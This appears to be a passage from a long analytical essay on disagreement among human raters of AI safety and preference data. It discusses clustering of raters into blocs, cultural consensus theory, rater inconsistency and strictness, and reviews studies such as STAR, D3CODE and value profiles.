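| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

The reward model predicts the minority's choices with less than 50% accuracy, which is worse than chance, once the other group is twice the minority's size.

The EM loop assigned all 60 simulated raters, split evenly between two groups, to the right group after four rounds. Chatbots trained for the worst-off group (MaxMin) then did better for minorities than chatbots trained on lopsided data. On one pair of groups, for example, GPT-4 judged responses by the minority's standard and preferred the MaxMin chatbot to the untrained one 55.6% of the time, compared with 45.0% for a chatbot trained on the 10-to-1 mix. But the MaxMin chatbot was trained on an even mix, so the fairer comparison is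 with the single-reward chatbot trained on the same mix, which reached 52.6%. With only 50 prompts in the test, the sampling error on each figure is about seven percentage points, so a three-point lead could easily be chance. *MPO* (2025) also lists practical drawbacks of the method, including unstable training and the resources needed to fit several reward models.

Chidambaram and colleagues use soft assignment and train a separate chatbot for each bloc with DPO. They then combine these into one chatbot, aiming to minimize the largest loss for any bloc. They tested the first stage on 1,500 simulated people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, whose answers followed the proportions in national polls. The best of the separate chatbots predicted choices better than a single chatbot for everybody did for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), but worse for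 Indonesia (71.5% against 73.2%) and Mexico (74.7% against 75.4%).

The separate chatbots did have wider margins between chosen and rejected answers in all four countries. The margins were also wider than those of chatbots trained on each person's true country. Chidambaram and colleagues take this as a sign of structure within countries. Since accuracy hardly changed, the wider margins might only mean that the chatbots were more confident.

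An experiment with three-way choices used three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites, and collected one choice per simulated person. Moving from two options to three raised accuracy from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposite personalities and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other. Both changes are in the direction the paper's theory predicts, but accuracy remained far below the roughly 76% achieved by training on the true groups. For the third personality, accuracy fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%.

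Work from 2026 continues the same alternating approach. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) fits one reward model per cluster of workers, as a compromise between one per person and one for everyone. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) pools feedback within each cluster while still revising the clusters, because estimates for single users are unreliable when each gives little feedback. It scores its clusters against users' true preference weights, which are unknown for ordinary raters. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) uses 60 simulated raters, programmed in three groups of 20 to favour concise, detailed or technical answers with 80% to 85% consistency.

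Researchers therefore built the groups into the MaxMin-RLHF, DPO and preference-averaging experiments. In the smallest MaxMin test, a sentiment classifier supplied 80% of the preferences, for positive film reviews, and a rule that shorter is better supplied the other 20%, so the groups weren't simulated people. Using known groups is the right way to check whether an algorithm can find blocs, because the researcher can count its mistakes. But it can't show that real raters form blocs, or that the algorithm would work on people whose preferences differ gradually, without clear divisions. Built-in groups also tend to be much more consistent than people.

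### Raters who contradict themselves

All these methods assume that a rater has preferences to find. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, checked this with real raters in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, where raters gave scores from 0 to 100 instead of choosing between two answers. They paired very similar prompts rated by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

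In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot replies, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. The typical rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, so a few people with many consistent pairs may be lowering the overall rate. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, 36% of pairs were inconsistent, but some of these pairs contained prompts that should have received different scores. When both prompts meant the same thing, the scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of pairs and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

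PRISM also contains repeats, where a rater scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. In 44 cases the scores differed by at least 15 points. One rater scored a chatbot's greeting 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 were "non-attitudes", where the rater had no real opinion, and that 14 were opinions formed on the spot. In one of those 14, a rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. These proportions describe only the contradictions, since the researchers had already excluded consistent repeats.

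The Bradley–Terry example suggests how such raters would affect inferred blocs, which Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test. If everyone answered a fifth of the comparisons by coin toss, the two blocs' rates would move from 0.90 and 0.20 to 0.82 and 0.26. The reward gaps would shrink from 2.20 and −1.39 to 1.52 and −1.05, and self-agreement would fall from 0.76 to 0.67. The blocs would still exist, but their preferences would look weaker and the blocs would be harder to detect.

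Random choices do more damage if they come from particular raters. A two-bloc model has no bloc for raters without preferences. After three comparisons, such a rater is equally likely to be placed in either bloc, and their choices then count as evidence of what that bloc prefers. Adding a third bloc for these raters would help, but only if each rater makes enough comparisons to distinguish indifference from a mild preference.

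Sensitivity to wording can also produce misleading blocs. Raters seldom see the same prompt, so two people who react to phrasing in the same way can appear to disagree because they read different phrasings. If a project sent one style of prompt to some raters and another style to the rest, a mixture model could group the raters by the wording they saw, and the resulting blocs could be misread as differences in values.

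Inconsistent raters also tend to be more lenient. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this link, since someone who rates nearly everything above 90 has no room to be inconsistent by 15 points. Still, a mixture model fitted to such ratings could find "strict" and "lenient" blocs that partly reflect differences in consistency. Demographic and psychological data wouldn't help separate consistent raters from inconsistent ones, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that these traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

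Removing unstable raters before looking for blocs can also bias the results. If these raters are more lenient on average, the remaining pool will be stricter than the original one, and a genuine lenient bloc could lose many of its members. Reporting the blocs with and without these raters would show how much removing them changes the result. Neither version would reveal raters who consistently read "helpful" as "informative" while others read it as "supportive", because raters who misread the question the same way every time still pass consistency tests.

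## Blocs that reflect differences in expertise

People who know a subject tend to give the same answers to questions about it, while people who guess match only by luck. Agreement can therefore be evidence of knowledge even when nobody has an answer key. Anthropologists often work without one, because they ask people about cultures they don't know themselves. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) built a model, which became known as cultural consensus theory, that estimates the right answers and each person's knowledge of them at the same time. In their example, tennis players would agree with one another more than non-players would on questions about tennis.

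The model makes three assumptions:

1. All raters share one answer key, so each question has the same right answer for everybody. For questions about a culture, "right" means right by that culture's beliefs.
2. Raters answer independently. Given the right answer, one rater's mistake doesn't make another rater's mistake more likely.
3. Each rater has a stable competence, which is the same chance of knowing the answer to every question. This implies that all the questions are equally hard.

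### The product rule

The product rule, κ = c₁c₂, which appeared above for two labels, holds for any number of labels, L, if a rater who doesn't know the answer picks a label at random. Two raters with competences c₁ and c₂ can then match in three ways:

- Both know the answer, with probability c₁c₂.
- One knows it and the other guesses it, with probability c₁(1 − c₂)/L + c₂(1 − c₁)/L.
- Neither knows it and they make the same guess, with probability (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)/L.

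These add up to

P(match) = c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁c₂)/L

Two raters who only guess among L labels match 1/L of the time. Correcting for chance, as in the formula for kappa, means subtracting 1/L from the two raters' agreement rate and dividing by 1 − 1/L. The result is c₁c₂, the product of their competences.

With two labels, an expert with a competence of 0.9 is right 95% of the time, and a novice with a competence of 0.3 is right 65% of the time. Their agreement looks like this:

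| Pair | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| An expert and a novice | 63.5% | 0.27 |
| Two novices | 54.5% | 0.09 |

Only the experts look like a bloc, as expected under a single key. Average-linkage clustering doesn't split the raters into experts and novices. Given three of each, it joins the experts at a distance of 0.19 and then adds the novices one at a time, at 0.73, 0.78 and 0.80. Stopping at two clusters leaves one novice alone and puts the other five raters together.

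The rule can also be used in reverse, to estimate competence from agreement. With three raters, the first one's competence is √(κ₁₂κ₁₃/κ₂₃). If an expert agrees with each of two novices at 0.27, and the novices agree with each other at 0.09, the expert's estimated competence is √(0.27 × 0.27/0.09) = 0.9. With more raters there are more equations than unknowns, so Romney and colleagues choose the competences that best fit all the pairs. The estimates are poor when raters share few items. For A, B and C in the invented table, the formula gives A a competence of 1.15, which is impossible because competence is a probability.

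Competences also determine how much each vote should count. The odds that an expert is right are 19 to 1, and a novice's odds are about 1.9 to 1. If errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, multiplying the odds of raters who agree gives the odds that their answer is right. Four novices who agree reach about 12 to 1, so one expert who disagrees with them is still more likely to be right. Five novices reach 22 to 1 and outweigh the expert.

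Few red-team projects collect enough labels to use this method well. Romney and colleagues calculate that when average competence is 0.7, nine people are needed for at least a 95% chance of settling a true-false question with 99% confidence. In the STAR red-teaming study, Weidinger and colleagues report an alpha of 0.47 when they reduce their scale to two labels. That alpha would imply an average competence of about 0.7 if all the raters shared one answer key, but each dialogue had only two or three raters.

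The simple rule also depends on how people guess. Suppose two raters know nothing and each marks a random 90% of transcripts safe. They match 82% of the time. A correction that assumes raters guess each label equally often turns this into 0.64, as if both had a competence of 0.8. Romney and colleagues suggest checking the result with covariance, which doesn't depend on which label a rater favours when guessing. For these two raters, both the covariance and Cohen's kappa are zero.

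### Checks against known answers

Romney and colleagues tested the model on 41 students who answered 40 true-false questions of general knowledge. They estimated competence twice, once from agreement alone and once from the students' scores. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.93 and averaged 0.54 and 0.49, respectively. In two multiple-choice class exams, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.89.

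The model also recovered 39 of the 40 answers. Its one error was to mark as true the claim that the star of *Spartacus* had the last name Burton, which most of the students believed. A shared misconception like this breaks the assumption of independent errors, and the model counts it as knowledge. With only four students, two strong and two weak, the model still recovered 37 answers.

The anthropologist James Boster walked Aguaruna people through gardens and asked them to name the manioc plants, a task where their culture determines the right answers. Those who agreed most with others also agreed most with themselves when he asked again. The model predicts this if people remember what they know and guess afresh on the rest. An expert's chance-corrected agreement with themselves would be about 0.9 and a novice's about 0.3. Someone who knew a different answer key as well as the experts know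 theirs would agree with the experts less but contradict themselves no more often than they do.

### The eigenvalue test

If one answer key explains all the agreement, one competence score per rater should be enough to reproduce the whole agreement matrix, apart from sampling error. Researchers check this with the matrix's eigenvalues, each of which measures how much of the agreement one pattern accounts for. By convention, the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second. The first eigenvector, which contains each rater's weight in the main pattern, should be all positive. For the general-knowledge test, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about 5.

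The invented table fails both parts of the test. Averaging the kappas within and between the two trios reduces some of the noise and gives 0.56 within each trio and −0.19 between them. With 1s on the diagonal, the averaged matrix has 2.67 and 1.56 as its two largest eigenvalues, a ratio of 1.7. Its first eigenvector has one sign for A, B and C and the opposite sign for D, E and F.

Three experts and three novices would produce eigenvalues of 2.98 and 0.91, a ratio of 3.3, and an all-positive eigenvector. The novices would also agree with one another barely better than chance, whereas D, E and F agree at 0.56.

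However, a failed test doesn't prove that there are two answer keys. Susan Weller asked people in a Guatemalan town to sort 27 diseases in two ways. For contagiousness, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%. For whether a disease needed hot or cold remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative weights. Romney and colleagues looked for a separate belief system among the 12 people with positive weights, but that group failed the test too. They concluded that the people had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

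It therefore makes sense to repeat the test inside each suspected bloc. Both trios in the invented table pass, with a ratio of 4.75, but this is weak evidence because three competence values can fit almost any three positive kappas.

Expertise can also produce two blocs under one key if raters know different subjects. Suppose transcripts 1 to 9 are all unsafe, but only A, B and C understand the slang insults in 4 to 6, and only D, E and F know the medicine doses in 7 to 9. If everyone marks unfamiliar material safe, the labels would look much like the invented ones. The raters would share a key, but their competence would vary by topic. The eigenvalue test can't show which assumption has failed.

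A pool that contains a small bloc can also pass the test. Suppose ten raters follow one key, two follow an unrelated one, and all twelve have a competence of 0.8. The first two eigenvalues are 6.76 and 1.64, a ratio of 4.1. The model then gives the two minority raters a competence of zero, as if they were guessing. The only evidence that they aren't guessing is their agreement with each other, which is 0.64. Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, propose another way to judge the model's fit.

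### Dawid and Skene's error rates

A single competence c doesn't distinguish a rater who misses unsafe transcripts from one who flags safe ones. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene's 1979 model does, because it gives each rater a confusion matrix. With two labels, two numbers determine the matrix: s, the share of unsafe transcripts the rater flags, and t, the share of safe transcripts the rater passes. The consensus model is the special case in which s and t are both (1 + c)/2.

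Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) describe in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* how researchers fit the model with expectation–maximization, which alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating the raters' confusion matrices. As in consensus theory, the raters' errors must be independent given the true label. The procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best, so the result can depend on the starting guess.

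A form of the product rule still holds for two labels. If a share p of the transcripts is unsafe, the covariance between two raters' labels is

p(1 − p)(s₁ + t₁ − 1)(s₂ + t₂ − 1)

so s + t − 1 takes the place of competence. A strict rater who flags 95% of unsafe transcripts and passes 65% of safe ones scores 0.6. So does a lenient rater who flags 65% and passes 95%. Raw agreement is less convenient, because different kinds of error can add further patterns to the matrix even when everyone shares a key. An eigenvalue test on raw agreement could mistake a difference in strictness for a second key.

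None of these calculations can establish which of two blocs is right. If every rater's competence changed from positive to negative, the products of their competences would stay the same, so a pool that was reliably wrong would fit equally well. Romney and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by ruling out negative competence. Traganitis and Giannakis try to separate honest workers from saboteurs by sorting raters into two groups by agreement, but to identify the honest group they need either one trusted rater or the assumption that most raters are honest.

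The majority assumption doesn't help with the invented table because the groups are equal in size. A trusted doctor could decide whether the doses in transcripts 7 to 9 are dangerous. But if the groups disagree about whether an insult counts as harm, choosing a trusted rater means choosing whose view of harm to adopt.

### Several answer keys

Later versions of consensus theory allow more than one key. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014) developed one for ratings on a continuous scale, and *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) extended it. Each rater follows one of several keys. The rater's private judgement of an item equals the key's value plus an error, which is larger for hard items and smaller for competent raters. The rater then converts this judgement to a score in their own way, perhaps by scoring everything higher or using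 only the ends of the scale, so a rater who is merely strict doesn't need a separate key.

Gürkan and Suchow's extension uses descriptions of the items from a pretrained neural network, so answers about one item help predict answers about similar ones. This is useful when most of the label table is empty. The extension also estimates the number of keys from the data.

In the simple two-label case with half the answers "unsafe" under each key, the product rule gains one term:

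κ = c₁c₂r

where r is the chance-corrected agreement between the two raters' keys, and equals 1 if they share a key. In the invented table, the majority labels of A, B and C match those of D, E and F on six transcripts out of twelve, so r is zero. The observed average of −0.19 between the trios is somewhat lower, but chance could account for the difference.

A group's separate answer key may reflect a shared attitude rather than different knowledge. In *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, Gürkan and Suchow (2024) applied a model with several answer keys to a survey in which 2,105 American adults answered 62 questions about AI. They found four groups, with 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. The smallest group was consistently more positive about AI than the others, and the group of 218 was consistently more negative. These look like general attitudes, so a person's "competence" in either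 group mostly measures how typical their attitude is of the group.

### Language models as raters

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) used consensus theory to compare ten language models with people in ten countries on questions from the World Values Survey. Some models had higher competence scores than people in some domains. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that a high score means the answers are close to the majority's, which isn't the same as knowing the culture better.

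Models can also agree strongly on the wrong answers. On questions about science and technology, they agreed with one another more than people did. Yet the models' consensus answer matched the human one on only 36% of questions in ethnically diverse countries and 48% in less diverse ones. Several of the models came from the same two families, Llama and Qwen, so their errors were probably strongly correlated. A red-team project that uses several related models as judges could get a very tight bloc in the same way.

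Another problem is that Pothugunta and Lalor discard the minus signs in the first eigenvector before they calculate competence. With the averaged kappas from the invented table, all six raters would get the maximum competence of 1, even though the two trios have opposite signs.

In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had one language model play four people from each country. Each country's panel showed a single consensus, although its members split on about one scenario in ten. Since the same model produced all four sets of answers, that consensus is poor evidence that the answers reflect knowledge of the country.

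### Experts and non-experts

To show that experts agree with each other more than other raters do, a study needs to measure agreement among experts, among non-experts, and between the two groups. A single figure can be very misleading. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time, or 0.26 after correction for chance, which is almost exactly what the product rule gives for an expert and a novice. But two groups with equal competences of 0.51 would produce the same figure, as would two highly competent groups with somewhat different answer keys.

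*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives a fuller comparison. The paid raters agreed with one another 72% of the time and with the researchers about 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 65% to 80% of the time. These figures don't suggest a large difference in competence. The rates may be similar because the researchers taught the raters their own standard, or because the task needed little specialist knowledge.

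Expert and non-expert labels are more likely to differ in medicine and security, but a project can't compare them if it assigns that material only to experts. STAR's medical professionals probably improved the labels on its medical dialogues, but the study doesn't show what other raters would have missed. A project could find out by sending a small random sample of those dialogues to both groups.

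Experts don't necessarily form one bloc. Sleep specialists, for instance, check overnight recordings for arousals, brief disruptions of sleep visible in brain activity. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, note that scorers' judgments vary considerably, particularly between institutions. Each institution may teach its own way of scoring, in which case highly competent specialists could form several blocs.

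The choice of standard affects who looks competent. Kraft and colleagues had eight professionals score recordings with and without an AI system's help. They judged the scores against both the clinical labels used to train the AI and a consensus of several annotators. They derived the consensus with a method that, like Dawid and Skene's, estimates the labels and the annotators' quality together. The AI did significantly better than the unaided professionals when judged against the clinical labels. That comparison favours the AI, which was trained on the same kind of labels, over a specialist who learned to score elsewhere.

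Help from the AI also reduced the variation between professionals. The suggestions may have corrected mistakes, but people who see the same suggestions will agree more even when the suggestions are wrong. Their labels are no longer independent, so the product rule would overestimate their competence.

### Lived experience in the STAR study

Weidinger and colleagues count lived experience as a form of expertise. When a dialogue attacked a demographic group, they usually gave it to raters from that group. They also had people from other groups rate some of these dialogues for comparison.

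According to the paper's text, raters from the targeted group flagged 45% of the dialogues and other raters flagged 30%. The paper's own table gives a much smaller gap:

| Rule | Targeted group | Other raters | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | under 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

The table is also inconsistent. If other raters flagged 41% under each rule, their combined rate must be about 41%. The overall gap may be closer to four points than to fifteen, so only the difference for hate speech is clear.

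Even this difference is mostly between ratings of different dialogues. Members of the targeted group alone rated 59% of the dialogues, outsiders alone rated 24%, and both groups rated 17%. If the dialogues that outsiders received were milder, the two groups' rates could differ even if they would have agreed on every dialogue. It would be fairer to compare their ratings on the 17% that both groups rated.

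The raters' written reasons are more informative about what separates the groups. Members of the targeted group more often flagged dialogues that referred to the group indirectly. This looks like a difference in knowledge, because somebody who doesn't recognise an allusion can't judge it. An outsider who learned what the allusion meant might well change their label.

They also flagged "positive" stereotypes more often. An outsider may recognise such a stereotype and still think praise is harmless. Outsiders more often flagged replies in which the model failed to challenge a user's offensive statement. This is a disagreement about what the model should do or how to read the rule, and it can arise even when both groups know the same facts.

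These explanations can produce the same flagging rates. If the targeted group's verdicts on hate speech were all correct, outsiders could reach their 41% rate by overlooking 18% of the violations, or by noticing every violation but considering the mildest ones acceptable.

Agreement within and between the groups would better distinguish a difference in expertise from a difference in values. If both groups share an answer key and the targeted group knows it better, outsiders should agree less with one another than with members of the targeted group. If outsiders have different values, they could agree with one another as much as members of the targeted group do. Weidinger and colleagues don't report these figures, and few of their dialogues would allow the comparison.

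STAR's third-rater step could also have helped separate missing knowledge from different standards if the first two raters had read each other's reasons and rated again. An outsider who changed their label after reading about an unfamiliar slur would probably have lacked knowledge, while one who understood the explanation and kept the same label would more likely have a different standard.

Attacks on the model provide weak evidence against a large difference in knowledge. Members of the targeted group carried out half of the attacks and outsiders carried out the other half, and both had similar success in making the model break the rules. The evidence is weak because a person can recognise an insult without being any better at getting a chatbot to produce one.

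Weidinger and colleagues also argue that affected communities provide a "more legitimate signal" about offence against themselves. This is a claim about the raters' authority, and it would still apply if outsiders understood every reference. A claim that these raters know more could be wrong, and other raters might acquire the same knowledge through training. The project has to decide how much extra weight the raters' authority deserves, because estimates of competence don't measure it.

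## Blocs that reflect shared values or shared strictness

Raters in a value-based bloc know as much as the other raters and understand the item and the question the same way, but they weigh the considerations differently, so the bloc has its own answer key. If the invented blocs are of this kind, A, B and C realise that the advice on doses in transcripts 7 to 9 could hurt somebody but think adults should be free to get it. D, E and F realise that the insults in transcripts 4 to 6 are cruel but don't think rudeness makes a chatbot unsafe.

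Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in treating values as stable principles that apply across situations and shape how people interpret information, make decisions and resolve trade-offs. If such values explain the split between the blocs, the split should follow the content of the items, so A, B and C should also flag new insults but not new advice on doses. The split should persist when the raters get the relevant facts, such as how much of a drug damages the liver. A values questionnaire that the raters complete separately should also predict which bloc each of them belongs to.

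Annotators' labels can reveal a bloc with shared values only on items where values conflict, because people with different values may well give the same labels on other items. In a sample of 10,000 real chatbot requests, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found a conflict between values in 25% of the requests for personal advice.

### Measured moral values and harm labels

The people who labelled social media comments for D3 then completed a moral questionnaire. Its 36 statements give each person separate scores from 1 to 5 for care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), authority, loyalty and purity. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) compares these scores with the labels.

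Individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variance in the ratings, countries for 2.9% and regions for 0.7%. Care and purity explained part of the differences between regions. People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive; for purity, the difference was 0.05 points. Both effects are statistically clear but small, since even the larger one is only about a tenth of a standard deviation on the five-point scale.

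Only care and purity helped to explain the regional differences, which suggests that the results don't just reflect a habit of choosing high numbers. Such a habit could raise people's scores on both the questionnaire and the offensiveness scale, but it should affect all six moral scores. (Poole and Jahanbakhsh use a questionnaire that corrects for this habit by subtracting each person's average score.) A more serious limitation is that these results concern the overall level of the ratings. Stronger moral concern could make someone stricter about every comment without changing which comments they consider worst.

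To see whether people with similar values label alike, Davani, Díaz and colleagues' *D3CODE* (2024) sorted the same raters into six clusters by their moral scores and calculated each cluster's Group Association Index (GAI). The GAI was between 0.97 and 1.05 for four clusters, so their members agreed with outsiders about as much as with one another. One cluster had a GAI of 1.46, higher than any region's. The paper describes this cluster inconsistently, once as agreeing more with the moral statements and twice as agreeing less, so it's hard to say what its members had in common.

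The remaining cluster contained the people who agreed least with the moral statements. Its GAI was 0.75, meaning that its members agreed less with one another than with outsiders, so people who reject the same principles evidently don't necessarily hold the same alternatives.

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether values affect people's reactions to particular content in *PluriHarms*. Their 100 raters scored 150 prompts for harm and completed questionnaires on topics including Schwartz's values, moral foundations and empathy. The researchers condensed the psychological answers into three broad factors, which they call weakly interpretable. People who leaned towards power and authority rather than universalism and benevolence reacted somewhat more to sexual content and less to child harm and unfairness. A value-based bloc should produce this kind of pattern, but the effects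 were very small.

Together, the psychological and demographic traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in the ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. The 2.3% may overstate what traits contribute. In a pool of 100 people, ten traits unrelated to the ratings would explain about a tenth of the variance between raters' average scores by chance. If differences between raters' averages made up a fifth of the total variance, those ten traits would explain 2% of the total.

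Noise in the ratings limits how much any trait can explain, and Ghafouri and colleagues found a lot of it in this dataset. Still, these studies give little reason to expect that a values questionnaire could sort individual raters into blocs. Their measures may be too general, since someone's views on authority don't determine what they think about a chatbot giving dosage advice.

### Value Profiles

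Another approach infers values from the labels themselves. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a rater's labels and write a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model then used this value profile to predict the rater's other labels.

The researchers measured usable information by how much the second model's predictions improved when it had information about the rater. Value profiles kept over 70% of the usable information in the rater's own example labels on each of the four large datasets. They also predicted labels better than demographics did on every dataset that had both, except OpinionQA, a survey of Americans' opinions.

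To find clusters, Sorensen and colleagues randomly chose 100 profiles as candidates. Their algorithm searches for the set of two, four or eight profiles that best predicts everyone's labels when each rater is matched to the profile that fits them. Raters don't need to have labeled any of the same items, because the model can apply a profile to items the rater never saw.

Two clusters kept 60% of the usable information in DICES, the dataset of chatbot safety ratings, and 51% in OpinionQA. Eight clusters gave predictions about as good as a separate profile for each rater did. On the other two large datasets, one on hate speech and one on moral judgements, eight clusters helped but kept a smaller share of the information. Either those raters differed in more ways or the algorithm missed the best grouping.

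In OpinionQA, one cluster consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of self-described liberals, although the algorithm had no demographic data. The raters' stated ideology is independent evidence that these clusters reflect political values. OpinionQA is also the easiest case, because the survey asked for political opinions.

The two DICES clusters are harder to interpret. One profile includes "High tolerance for offensive language" and the other "Sensitivity to potential harm". Sorensen and colleagues conclude that overall sensitivity to toxicity is an important dimension of disagreement. With four clusters, they find more nuanced profiles, such as one that stresses context and intent. These four clusters cut across all the demographic groups.

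These profiles can't confirm that the raters hold the values described, because the descriptions come from the labels they are meant to explain. A rater who usually answers "no" out of habit would also get a profile about tolerance. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values could fit the same ratings, and that the model may choose among them arbitrarily.

Value profiles also lose information. When Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to predict individual harm scores, its average error was 26.3 points out of 100 with no information about the rater, 23.3 with a value profile, and 19.6 with up to 100 of the rater's own scores. Some of what the profile missed may be how the rater uses the scale, which is obvious from the scores but not from a description of values.

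### Strictness and kappa

Strictness is how severe an item must be before a rater flags it. Two raters can agree completely about which transcripts are worse and still look as if they disagree. Suppose they rank twelve transcripts identically, but one flags the top three and the other flags the top nine. They match on the three worst and the three mildest, so observed agreement is 0.5. Expected agreement is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375, and

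κ = (0.5 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.2

A lenient rater and a strict rater with these flagging rates cannot get a kappa above 0.2. Three lenient raters and three strict ones would therefore form two blocs, with a kappa of 1 within each and 0.2 between them, even though all six rank the items the same way.

When raters differ only in strictness, the stricter rater flags everything the more lenient one flags. In the invented table, every rater flags six transcripts, so if they shared a ranking, their labels would be identical. Their labels differ, so strictness alone doesn't explain what divides A, B and C from D, E and F.

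Real labels contain noise, so researchers need a model to separate the two. *VetScore* (2026) uses one for ratings of how much harm claims in veterinary answers could do, where Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.451. Its partial credit model gives each claim a level of harm, h, and each rater a threshold, tₖ, for every step up the scale:

ln(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = h − tₖ

When a claim's harm equals the threshold, the rater is equally likely to give either score. If the only scores are "safe" and "unsafe", each rater has one threshold. A strict rater with a threshold of 0 labels a claim with a harm level of 1 "unsafe" 73% of the time, while a lenient rater with a threshold of 2 does so 27% of the time. *VetScore* uses the estimated thresholds to correct for each rater's use of the scale before combining scores.

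The model uses one scale of harm for everybody, so it doesn't explain value-based blocs. All six raters in the invented table would get the same threshold. Since three of them flag transcript 4, the model would give each rater a 0.5 probability of flagging it. A, B and C are 0.5 above that probability and D, E and F are 0.5 below it, while on transcript 7 the signs reverse. Clustering these differences, or residuals, is a way to look for blocs after removing the effect of strictness.

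*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) tried to compare rater severity with item-level variation in its own annotations. For sensitive content, the standard deviation was 1.50 across items and 0.31 across annotators. The paper infers that a substantial share of disagreement is specific to the items. But the model's item term is the same for both people who rated an item, so it mostly captures what they agree on. The result shows that items varied more than annotators did, but doesn't explain why annotators disagreed.

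### Strict and lenient raters in practice

Large differences in flagging rates are common. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, clustered 348 people who had labelled English tweets as sexist or not:

| Cluster | Raters | Share of tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 75 | 22% |
| Middle | 224 | 44% |
| High | 49 | 64% |

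Spanish raters, most of them different people, split into similar clusters that flagged 27%, 47% and 68%. In English, cluster membership was not significantly associated with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country.

The method partly guarantees this result. It describes each rater by their flagging rate, their agreement with the majority and the entropy of their labels, which measures how evenly they split between "yes" and "no" and depends only on the flagging rate. Any pool with a smooth spread of strictness would therefore divide into low, middle and high clusters. (For Spanish, the silhouette score favoured two clusters, but the researchers chose three to keep different flagging rates apart.)

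The spread in flagging rates is probably real. Each rater labelled about 57 tweets. If they had all applied the same standard to randomly chosen tweets, about 95% of raters would have flagged between 29% and 55% of their tweets, but the actual rates ranged from 10.5% to 93%. However, each group of six raters saw a different set of tweets, so some raters may look strict because their set contained more sexism.

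Checking whether the high cluster also flagged the tweets that the low cluster flagged would help to show whether the clusters differ only in strictness, but raw counts are misleading. Even if the two clusters made unrelated judgements, their flagging rates alone would make the high cluster the one that flagged the tweet in about 86% of their disagreements. If the clusters shared a ranking of the tweets and there were no noise, the figure would be 100%.

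Training can exaggerate such differences. Mohammadi and colleagues fine-tuned a model for each cluster, then trained it further with DPO on only the tweets where the clusters disagreed. Afterwards, the low cluster's model flagged 1.5% of tweets and the high cluster's flagged 95.3%. Adding tweets where the clusters agreed brought these figures back to 22.8% and 55.0%.

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) provides better evidence of shared rankings. Four raters with lived experience of disability scored 175 prompts from 1 to 5 for harm. Their median scores ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the twelve categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. This suggests that they differed greatly in strictness but little in priorities, at least between categories. Averages over ten or more prompts can hide disagreement about particular prompts. When pairs of the same raters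 judged whether a chatbot's replies were harmful, kappa averaged only 0.31, and it was lowest for replies that expressed pity or ignored someone's disability.

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* distinguishes how severe an item seems to a rater from the score the rater chooses. It measures two abilities against a reference verdict of safe or unsafe. "Ordering" is high if the share of unsafe items rises with each step up the scale. "Discrimination" is the chance that a random unsafe item gets a higher score than a random safe one.

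When trained experts supplied the verdicts on AI-generated images, Latinx and East Asian groups scored lowest on ordering but about as well as other groups on discrimination. They broadly separated safe images from unsafe ones, but their finer distinctions matched the experts' less well. When the rest of the crowd supplied the verdicts, Black groups scored lowest on both measures. The severity ratings they gave were the same in both comparisons, so how they used the scale is unlikely to explain the result by itself. They probably differed from the rest of the crowd on which images were severe, and the paper suggests that the experts' guidelines covered harms to marginalised groups better than the crowd's judgement did.

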